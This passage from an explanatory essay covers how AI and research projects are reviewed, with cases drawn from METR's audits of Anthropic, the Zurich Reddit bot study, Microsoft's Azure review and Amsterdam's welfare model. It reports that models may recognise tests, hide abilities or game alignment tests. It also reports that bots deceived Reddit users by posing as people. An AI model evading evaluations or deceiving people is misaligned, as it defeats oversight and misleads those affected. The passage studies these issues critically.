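| Method | Read the framework as it stands | Turn it into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary report |
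| If the company isn't complying | Nothing is delayed | Certain actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review is of little use to outsiders. Suppose a company's framework requires it to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before launch. A reviewer who sees only an organisation chart can confirm that someone is in charge of the test, but not that anyone ran it. The company could still announce an independent review, which would be ethics washing. The middle level adds internal documents and staff interviews, which would probably reveal if the test had been skipped.

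Compliance reviews may also help concerns get past middle managers. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields that found employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. But staff can also start censoring themselves around the reviewers.

The most serious drawback of outside review is probably the security risk, since reviewers see things that thieves would like to steal. In the paper's main example, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to get at Capital One's banking data. The paper also cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year from all kinds of outsiders, which is a reason to control what reviewers can copy but hardly a reason to keep them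 out. Fees and staff time are a bigger obstacle for small companies.

These reviews are voluntary. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission them when the paper appeared, but a company that expects an embarrassing result has a strong incentive to choose the minimalist options.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, so it has faced most of the problems above. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out.

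METR published its review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

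The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which makes the "low" rating much less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists some of the reasons for doubt among its limitations. Anthropic's models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and might have stronger hidden abilities. Anthropic also monitors what its models do inside the company, but after seeing examples left out of the public version, the reviewers thought this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

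A more independent reviewer would have had the same difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Training may also simply have taught models to game the alignment tests. Reviewers of frontier models have no equivalent of the accounting standard that an accountant checks a company's books against, so they still rely heavily on judgement. It therefore matters a great deal who the reviewers are and who can silence them.

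Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues write that its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusion. In May, METR (2026) had also been blunt about Anthropic's February report, in which the company said there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small to show much, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since.

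Anthropic has since changed the terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, it said it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories it set beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Greater access has not yet given the public much more to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but withholding the information also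 benefits Anthropic commercially. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but adds that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, and some don't. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. It has about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded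 by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that METR was always the intended recipient but concedes there is no proof. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

The last point and the one about friendships are the most serious. Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with the people being audited would have to withdraw from the audit. The free models probably influence METR less than a fee would, because it can't pay salaries with them, though its research would suffer without them.

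METR has shown that it will publish criticism Anthropic doesn't welcome. But we can't tell from its record what it would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to release, because in each of these three reviews of risk claims it agreed with the company that the risk was low. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would also have agreed if the risk really was low.

### Ways to pay and appoint reviewers

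The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed the rules for a randomly chosen group. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

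The economists introduced these changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled money, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. The experiment also depended on being able to measure the smoke again. Someone could repeat an audit of the supermarket's hiring tool in much the same way, but nobody can yet reliably repeat an assessment of the risk that a frontier model will deceive its developers.

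| Remedy | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| *Pooled funding*: companies pay into a fund, and the fund pays the reviewers | Someone has to run the fund, and careful companies help to pay for reviews of careless ones | A big contributor can threaten to leave a voluntary fund |
| *Assigned auditors*: a regulator or a lottery chooses | Some companies get a reviewer who knows little about their product | Where there are few experts, most of them know the people they review |
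| *Rotation*: a new reviewer every few years | Each newcomer has to learn the system from the beginning | The company may still choose the successor |
| *A ban on other paid work* for the same client | Fewer candidates and higher fees | Friendships, and hopes of a job at the company |
| *A right to publish* | Possible leaks, and staff who speak less freely | The company may redact the evidence, and nobody has to act on the findings |
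| *Guaranteed access* to people, records and systems | Staff time and security precautions | Reviewers may lack a method that would find the problem |

Rotating reviewers is a poor fit for frontier AI at the moment. If a reviewer needs six months to understand a company's systems, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year term. It would take up a tenth of a five-year term, which is the limit American law sets for the partner who leads a public company's financial audit.

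A ban on other paid work would affect some existing arrangements. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring its Claude models to business customers. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but a critical report could still upset the evaluators' colleagues who are trying to sell Claude. Under a ban, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating for Anthropic and selling Claude.

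A right to publish is a small burden compared with most of the other remedies, and its absence does a lot of damage. Auditors of New York's hiring tools could do honest work that the client then declined to post. The contract should give the company a few weeks to correct errors and point out security details, after which the reviewer should be free to publish. Any redactions should leave a visible gap, as they did in METR's November assessment.

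No regulator will assign the supermarket chain an auditor, but the chain can imitate the Gujarat experiment cheaply. Directors who don't run the business could find three qualified firms and choose one at random. They could pay the whole fee before the work starts and sign a three-year contract that the chain can't cancel because of a bad finding. The firm might still soften its report in the hope of being chosen again, so a second firm should repeat part of the audit.

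A lottery would achieve less for frontier models, because only a few organisations could audit them. Pooled money could train more auditors, but that will take years. Until then, the most useful step is to guarantee existing reviewers' access in a fixed-term contract, so that a company can't end it when a report is inconvenient.

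## Following a project after approval

An approval covers a project as it was when the reviewers saw it, so even a correct approval may not cover the system in use later. The supermarket's board approved a tool that scored applicants for store jobs, on condition that the engineers closed the age gap. A year later, the engineers may have retrained the tool twice, head office may be using its scores to decide promotions, and nobody may have compared older and younger applicants since the launch.

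If there is a 3% chance each month of a change that would have altered the verdict, about half of all approvals will be out of date after two years. With yearly checks, such a change would go unnoticed for six months on average.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich spent four months running AI bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The bots wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and the users didn't know they were arguing with software. The bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). For some comments, another model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts.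 These personalised comments had the highest success rate, 18%.

In 2024 the university's ethics committee reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", a spokeswoman told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). One of the project's four studies would put chatbots in online forums. The committee warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the university added that the committee's decisions are "not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own work.

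The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, arguing that the subject was important enough to justify this. They told the moderators only after the experiment was over. It is hard to see how they could have followed the committee's advice to comply with the forum's rules, because the study depended on posting comments from bots that pass for people. Taken seriously, the advice amounted to a refusal, and the committee should have said so. The researchers instead described the study as approved.

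The researchers also changed the study along the way. The forum's moderators say that the committee had considered arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. *Did AI Bots Secretly Invade Reddit Forum* (2025), by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America, repeats the claim that the committee wasn't consulted but adds no evidence. The university's description of the project as "value-based" fits the moderators' account. The switch mattered because guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics to persuade them raises privacy questions that a general argument doesn't.

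After the secret experiment on Reddit users, the committee issued a formal warning, though the university still defended the study's value to society. The researchers agreed not to publish their results. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the committee will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Withholding the results denies the researchers their reward, but it also removes most of the benefit that could have justified the experiment, and it doesn't undo the deception of the users.

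The committee saw most of the problem before the study began, but it needed someone to email the researchers before the first comment and ask for the moderators' written permission.

### What Microsoft could see

In May 2025, after months of complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company and an outside firm it hired had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices. It also couldn't see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support under contract.

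On 6 August the Guardian and two partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's own servers, using its Azure cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, although the reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to surveil civilians.

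Nine days later Microsoft announced a new review led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the article contained "additional and precise allegations". It may have had another reason. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, report that people within the company feared staff had concealed information from the May review. Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program* reports that the suspected employees were based in Israel. Both accounts rest on the Guardian's reporting, and Microsoft has not confirmed them.

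On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) mentions the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

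Privacy explains less of the May result than this implies, because the new reviewers didn't open the customer's files either. They found their evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, much of which must have existed in May. But the new reviewers had a different question, which they could answer from these records. An invoice can show that a particular customer rents an enormous amount of storage in the Netherlands, but not whether a product has harmed people. If the suspicion about staff is correct, the May review also relied on people who had reasons to keep quiet. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary didn't "have to be a genius to figure it out".

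Shareholder critics make a similar point. IPJC (2026), a document supporting a shareholder proposal, rightly stresses that the Guardian, not Microsoft's human rights checks, identified the misuse. But it also says Microsoft confirmed that its cloud held mass surveillance data, which is an overstatement. Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the reporting, and since it never looked at the files, it can't say what was in them.

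Withdrawing the services probably did little for the people on the recordings, because the data had probably been gone for weeks by the time Microsoft acted. According to the Guardian text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

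### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam checked its system much more thoroughly. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They had found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

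The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the safeguards. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The designers chose a model whose predictions staff could understand. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists a human rights assessment and training to stop staff trusting the model too much. After the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

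The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so putting everyone through the algorithm was disproportionate.

The city tested the model anyway, running it on the previous year's applications and having experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, a rate about 30% higher for the non-Dutch group. The team then *reweighted* the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse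 among the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

In summer 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on every new application and, unlike before, acted on its flags. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* dates the pilot to June to August, while the register gives April to July.

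| Who screened the applications | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations, when the point had been to have fewer, and it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Part of the reason was the data. More than half of the past cases used for training deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Among the training cases, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications deserve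 investigation and training cases split evenly, the odds shrink to

1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. On those assumptions, roughly ten in every eleven people just above the line would have done nothing to deserve an investigation. The city could have fixed this easily by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

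In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024 as political pressure grew, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros on it.

The city's defenders can argue that the review worked. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city wanted to see whether the model worked and had not decided to continue no matter what. The city measured bias before and during the pilot, and stopped the project because it disliked the results. It also gave journalists the model and ran their tests on data it couldn't legally share, and few governments have done as much.

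The case that the review came late is stronger, though the council's objection is only part of it. The council would presumably have opposed an unbiased model too, so the pilot's bias didn't prove the council right about people's rights. Its argument about proportionality had more support once the model turned out to be no better than the caseworkers. The more serious criticism is that the city used a newly corrected model on real applicants when it had already shown how to test one harmlessly. Another silent run on new applications might have revealed the reversed bias before anyone was investigated because of it.

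The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model replaced the caseworkers completely. The city therefore couldn't tell whether the model was less fair than the caseworkers would have been that summer. The caseworkers had also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. If they had kept screening a randomly chosen half of the applications, the city could have compared the two and exposed half as many people to the model.

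The register now lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, as last edited in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Another city that copied the design from the register would see what was hoped for the model but not its results.

### Conditions that expire

Each condition of approval needs a person responsible for it, a deadline and a test, and the approval should lapse if the condition isn't met in time. For the supermarket's tool, the lead engineer might have until 1 March to show that the age gap is below the agreed limit. If the engineer hasn't shown this by then, the supermarket has to stop using the tool. If approvals don't lapse, a busy team can keep its approval by doing nothing, as the Zurich researchers did.

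Companies should write their corrective plans this way too. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, Microsoft promises stricter checks before national security contracts, clearer guidance for staff and a review of what should trigger extra scrutiny. These steps are sensible, but the plan has hardly any deadlines, so outsiders won't know when a step is overdue.

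### Changes that bring a project back

American research rules bar investigators from changing an approved study until the IRB approves the change, except to remove an immediate hazard. Under such a rule, the Zurich researchers would have had to return to the committee before personalising their comments. Software teams can't follow that rule literally. If the supermarket's engineers update their tool every week and each review takes two working days, one reviewer would spend 104 days a year on that tool alone. It is more practical to agree at approval which changes will trigger a response, and to match the response to the change.

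| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Engineers retrain the hiring tool | Rerun the age comparison automatically, and call the reviewers if the gap grows |
| The use | Head office wants the scores for promotions | A new review before anyone uses them |
| The people affected | The chain starts hiring 16-year-olds | Test the tool on that group first |
| The scale | A cloud customer's storage triples in a year | Ask the customer why |
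| The evidence | A newspaper makes a specific allegation | Open a review within days, led by someone who took no part in the approval |

A supplier can monitor how much a customer uses its service without reading the customer's files, because it bills for that use. Most customers that grow quickly are just doing well, so using rapid growth as a trigger for questions will produce many false alarms, but asking politely takes little effort. Microsoft could have asked Unit 8200 about its use years before the Guardian investigated. The unit might have lied, but a false answer would at least have given Microsoft grounds to end the contract.

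Some changes happen too gradually to trigger another review. For example, applicants may slowly learn which words raise their scores in the hiring tool. Scheduled reviews, perhaps once a year for a tool like this one, cover these gradual changes.

### Complaints and the power to withdraw

People can't complain about something they haven't noticed. The Reddit users didn't know they were in an experiment, and the Palestinians who were recorded could hardly have known which company stored the recordings. In both cases, insiders knew the most about what was happening. Microsoft has since opened a channel where employees can report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish, and a separate team follows up. This is probably the most useful item in its plan, because someone at the company may well have understood what the storage was for.

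An employee channel does not help outsiders, so a company should also tell the people affected by a system that the system exists and where they can object. Complaints should go directly to the reviewers, because a product team will tend to treat each one as a separate bug to fix and may never mention the pattern.

Reviewers also need the power to suspend a project before they have all the facts. The Zurich committee could only issue a warning after the event. A company's rules can allow its review board to suspend a project, as an American IRB can. To limit needless blocks, the rules could end a suspension after two weeks unless the reviewers confirm it, and let the developers present their side in the meantime.

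Withdrawing a tool takes preparation. If the supermarket chain has dismissed everyone who knew how to sort applications by hand, suspending the tool stops all hiring, and managers will resist it however bad the tool is. The chain should keep the old process usable for the first year.

### When a pilot helps

A staged release starts with a dry run, in which the system makes predictions that nobody acts on. The system then goes to a small group, and to everyone only if the results stay within limits the reviewers wrote down beforehand. This can reduce both missed harms and needless blocks. Suppose the supermarket gets 20,000 applications a year and the tool would wrongly reject an extra 2% of them. A full launch would harm 400 people in its first year. A pilot with 1,000 applicants would harm 20, after which the company could stop. If the tool is sound, the pilot can also convince a board that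 would otherwise have refused it, though everyone outside the pilot has to wait somewhat longer.

All of this depends on whether the pilot can detect the harm. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a gap the size of the one Amsterdam found. With 500 men and 500 women, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 3,200 of each. A small pilot of a tool like this therefore harms some people and usually misses the gap anyway. A dry run on several thousand old applications is safer and more informative.

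Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's dry run is a partial counterexample, since it exposed the first model's bias before the model had affected anyone. But only a live pilot can show how staff respond to a flag, or whether a wrongly flagged applicant gives up and goes without benefits.

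A pilot merely moves the harm onto its participants when a dry run would have answered the question, or when nobody intends to stop the project whatever the result. A person who needs welfare to pay the rent can't realistically refuse to have a model screen the application, so the city owes that person more protection than it would owe a volunteer trying a new chatbot, who can close it. At a minimum, the city should tell applicants about the pilot, keep paying an advance while it investigates a flag from the model, and afterwards repair the harm the investigation caused to everyone the model wrongly flagged.

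## Measuring how often a review is wrong

Following up on an approved project can show that the approval was a mistake, but a review body also needs to know how often it makes mistakes. This is hard to measure because missed harms tend to appear late or never, and a blocked project has no outcome to compare with what the reviewers feared. Flags are much easier to count, but their number is a poor measure of a review's quality.

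Suppose a review covers 1,000 projects, 50 of which have a serious problem. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Developers then learn to game the review, and its sensitivity drops to 50%.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic projects flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Acceptable projects flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Total flags | 135 | 120 |
| Problematic projects passed | 10 | 25 |

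An outsider would see 15 fewer flags, a change that could easily happen by chance from one year to the next. Meanwhile, the number of harmful projects that passed review has risen from 10 to 25.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is no better. Before the gaming, the review reaches the right verdict on 895 of the 1,000 projects, but a board that approved everything would do so on 950.

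The AI conference NeurIPS has its technical reviewers flag papers for a separate ethics review. The share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. In 2022, reviewers of the main group of papers could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and they did so 80 times. In 2023, the form required them to name an area. Excluding those 80 flags, the rate for the main group rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. The organisers of the ethics review believed that trends like the overall fall meant researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the change in the form could also explain the fall.

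### Re-examining approved projects

To look for misses directly, a review body can extend the random checks of low-risk projects to everything it approves, with new reviewers examining each sampled project from the beginning. Before the gaming, the review passes 865 projects, 10 of them bad. The chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of the 10 is

1 − (765/865 × 764/864 × … × 756/856) ≈ 71%

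Each of the ten fractions is the chance that one more bad project stays out of the sample. So 29% of the time, the sample contains none of the 10 misses.

If the new reviewers find one miss, the best estimate is eight or nine misses among the 865, which is close to the truth. But the result is compatible with any number from one to about 45, so the review's sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% to 98%. After the gaming, the same exercise would find about three misses on average, but one time in five it would find one or none. A single sample of this size therefore can't reliably distinguish the review before the gaming from the review after it. Several years of samples could, and re-examining 100 projects a year adds only about a tenth to the work of reviewing 1,000.

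These figures assume that the new reviewers recognise every miss in front of them. If they recognise 80%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 71% to about 62%. If they share the first reviewers' blind spots, they may find nothing however many projects they examine. METR raised this kind of doubt about Anthropic's methods. The new reviewers should therefore test the system and not just reread the file. In a second review, the New York State Comptroller counted 17 potential problems where the city had found one. Mixing in a few refused projects without labels would also provide some evidence about needless blocks.

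### Planting test cases

A review body can also submit invented projects with a known serious problem and count how many its reviewers catch. Because the answer is known beforehand, this takes far fewer cases. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, their sensitivity on cases like these is probably between 61% and 92%. The body can measure the false-positive rate by mixing in invented projects with nothing seriously wrong.

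Test-writers can plant only the problems they have thought of. Planted cases also test the reviewers, not the whole process. The reviewers in the table were as skilled after the gaming as before it, so they might still catch 80% of planted projects with honest descriptions. Some planted projects should therefore have the evasive descriptions that real developers use.

The best-known test of this kind was GAO's undercover investigation of research ethics boards (IRBs), which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. GAO's investigators invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of "significant risk". The investigators forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher, then sent the proposal to three independent IRBs.

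One board approved the study unanimously. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe", and its main request was a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board didn't check this in the agency's online database. The other two boards asked for so much evidence that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

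One of the three boards approved the study, but three boards are too few to show how often boards miss dangerous studies. The true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The investigators had also picked boards with light initial paperwork, which may not be typical. They submitted no acceptable study, so a board that refused everything would have passed the test. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, so even the two that stopped the study missed a serious problem with it.

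The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, which used a mailbox as its office address and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board. It also approved a formal assurance from the invented company, which promised to protect research subjects and named the fake board as its reviewer. The office responsible had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials said they didn't check whether the information was true.

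Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, announced the next month that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The closure may have been deserved, but the threat of closure also pushes other boards towards needless blocks. In routine testing, a failed test should lead to training. The body can tell its reviewers that planted cases will arrive during the year without saying when.

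### Giving the same project to several boards

Suppose two boards independently apply the same standard to the same projects and reach opposite verdicts on 20% of them. One board must be wrong in each disagreement, so the boards' average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right, because both boards may have missed the same problem.

In England the Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends one application to many of them as an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. In the first, a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections received nine provisional opinions, meaning that the committees wanted changes or answers first, and six unfavourable ones. In the second, a study of sleeping boxes for newborn babies received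 15 provisional opinions and five unfavourable ones. Because the committees knew these were exercises, some seemed to overcompensate, while others made curiously few comments. They also couldn't question the researchers, whose answers might have turned some refusals into approvals.

A third exercise came closer to a real review. Researchers planning a trial on premature babies who needed blood transfusions submitted it to 12 committees that didn't know they were being tested, and answered their questions. Nine committees eventually approved the trial and three refused. If there is one right answer, at least a quarter of the committees got it wrong. But all three that refused objected to enrolling babies by default unless someone opted out. The other nine knowingly accepted this, so the split looks more like a disagreement about values than a mistake about the facts.

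The committees' concerns varied more than their verdicts. On the herbal medicine trial, they raised 130 different themes, and only eight came up in more than half the committees. The changes a researcher has to make therefore depend a lot on which committee reviews the application.

Duplicate review can also give an estimate of how many problems both boards missed. Suppose two boards each find 40 real problems among the 1,000 projects, and 32 of these are the same. The second board found 80% of the first board's problems, so it probably found about 80% of all of them, which makes the total 50:

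40 × 40 / 32 = 50

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The method underestimates the misses when some problems are hard for every board to spot. If 50 projects are bad and both boards find the same 40, the formula gives a total of 40 and no misses, although 10 bad projects have got through.

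### What AI conferences have found

The only sizeable duplicate test of AI ethics review in these studies looked at triage at NeurIPS. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that 882 papers went to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers weren't guessing, but the committees disagreed about most of the papers that either one flagged.

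Some disagreement is normal at a conference. On whether to accept a paper at all, the committees differed for 23% of papers, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

Specialist ethics reviewers then examined the flagged papers, usually in pairs, and they often disagreed too. Going by the percentages Bengio and colleagues give, both specialists saw no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers that two of them reviewed, they split on another 26%, and neither cleared the remaining 39%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them.

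The organisers also searched the submissions for datasets that their creators had withdrawn and for topics such as surveillance, and found papers that nobody had flagged. A keyword search takes little effort and is worth doing every year, but it finds only the kinds of problem that someone has already listed. The organisers acknowledged that they didn't know how many papers they had missed.

The next year's figures show how two measures of needless flags can differ. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 81 papers about datasets and benchmarks, and that 31 had confirmed ethical issues. So 62% of the flags were needless. But the conference received 447 such papers, and if few of the unflagged ones had problems, the false-positive rate was only about 12%. (A later NeurIPS count gives 112 flags instead of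 81, without explaining the difference.)

A needless flag at NeurIPS takes up a specialist's time but seldom stops a paper. In 2021 the organisers rejected one paper from the main group on ethical grounds. Other conferences also have trouble with needless flags. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, write that a "huge majority" of flagged papers in their language-technology review system arrived without a justification. A form that required a reason for every flag would prevent some needless flags and help specialists assess the rest.

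### Tracing incidents back to the review

When an approved project causes harm, investigators can check its file for what the reviewers knew. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of antipsychotic medication after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. Kutz recounts that the drug's warning label listed some of these serious side effects, but the IRB had failed to make sure that participants heard about them. Cases like this are the most convincing evidence of a miss, because the harm happened and the file shows where the review failed.

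Known incidents are a poor basis for an error rate, because most misses never come to light. Suppose only three of the 10 misses in the first column of the table become known. The review body would then count 40 problems caught and three missed, and report a sensitivity of 93%. It would also look worse if it improved its complaints process, because more of its misses would surface.

Hindsight is the other difficulty, because someone who knows that a patient died will see warnings in the file that looked unremarkable at the time. To reduce this bias, a review body can remove the outcome from the file, mix the file with those of ten similar projects that caused no known harm, and ask reviewers who don't know the case which projects they would have flagged. If they flag most of the other projects too, the warning signs weren't as clear as they now seem.

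### Estimating needless blocks

Needless blocks are harder to trace, because there is no incident to start from. The review body can follow what happens to projects after a refusal:

- *Appeals.* A successful appeal suggests a needless block, but developers appeal the cases they expect to win and can afford to pursue. If they appeal 20 of the 95 needless flags and win 15, the other 80 stay invisible.
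- *Withdrawn projects.* The team may have given up because of the review, or because the idea was bad.
- *Projects approved later.* If the team changed nothing of substance, the first refusal was probably needless. If it made real changes, a second board can judge the original version.
- *Similar projects elsewhere.* Another company may launch what this one refused. Its results are useful evidence if its users and safeguards are comparable.

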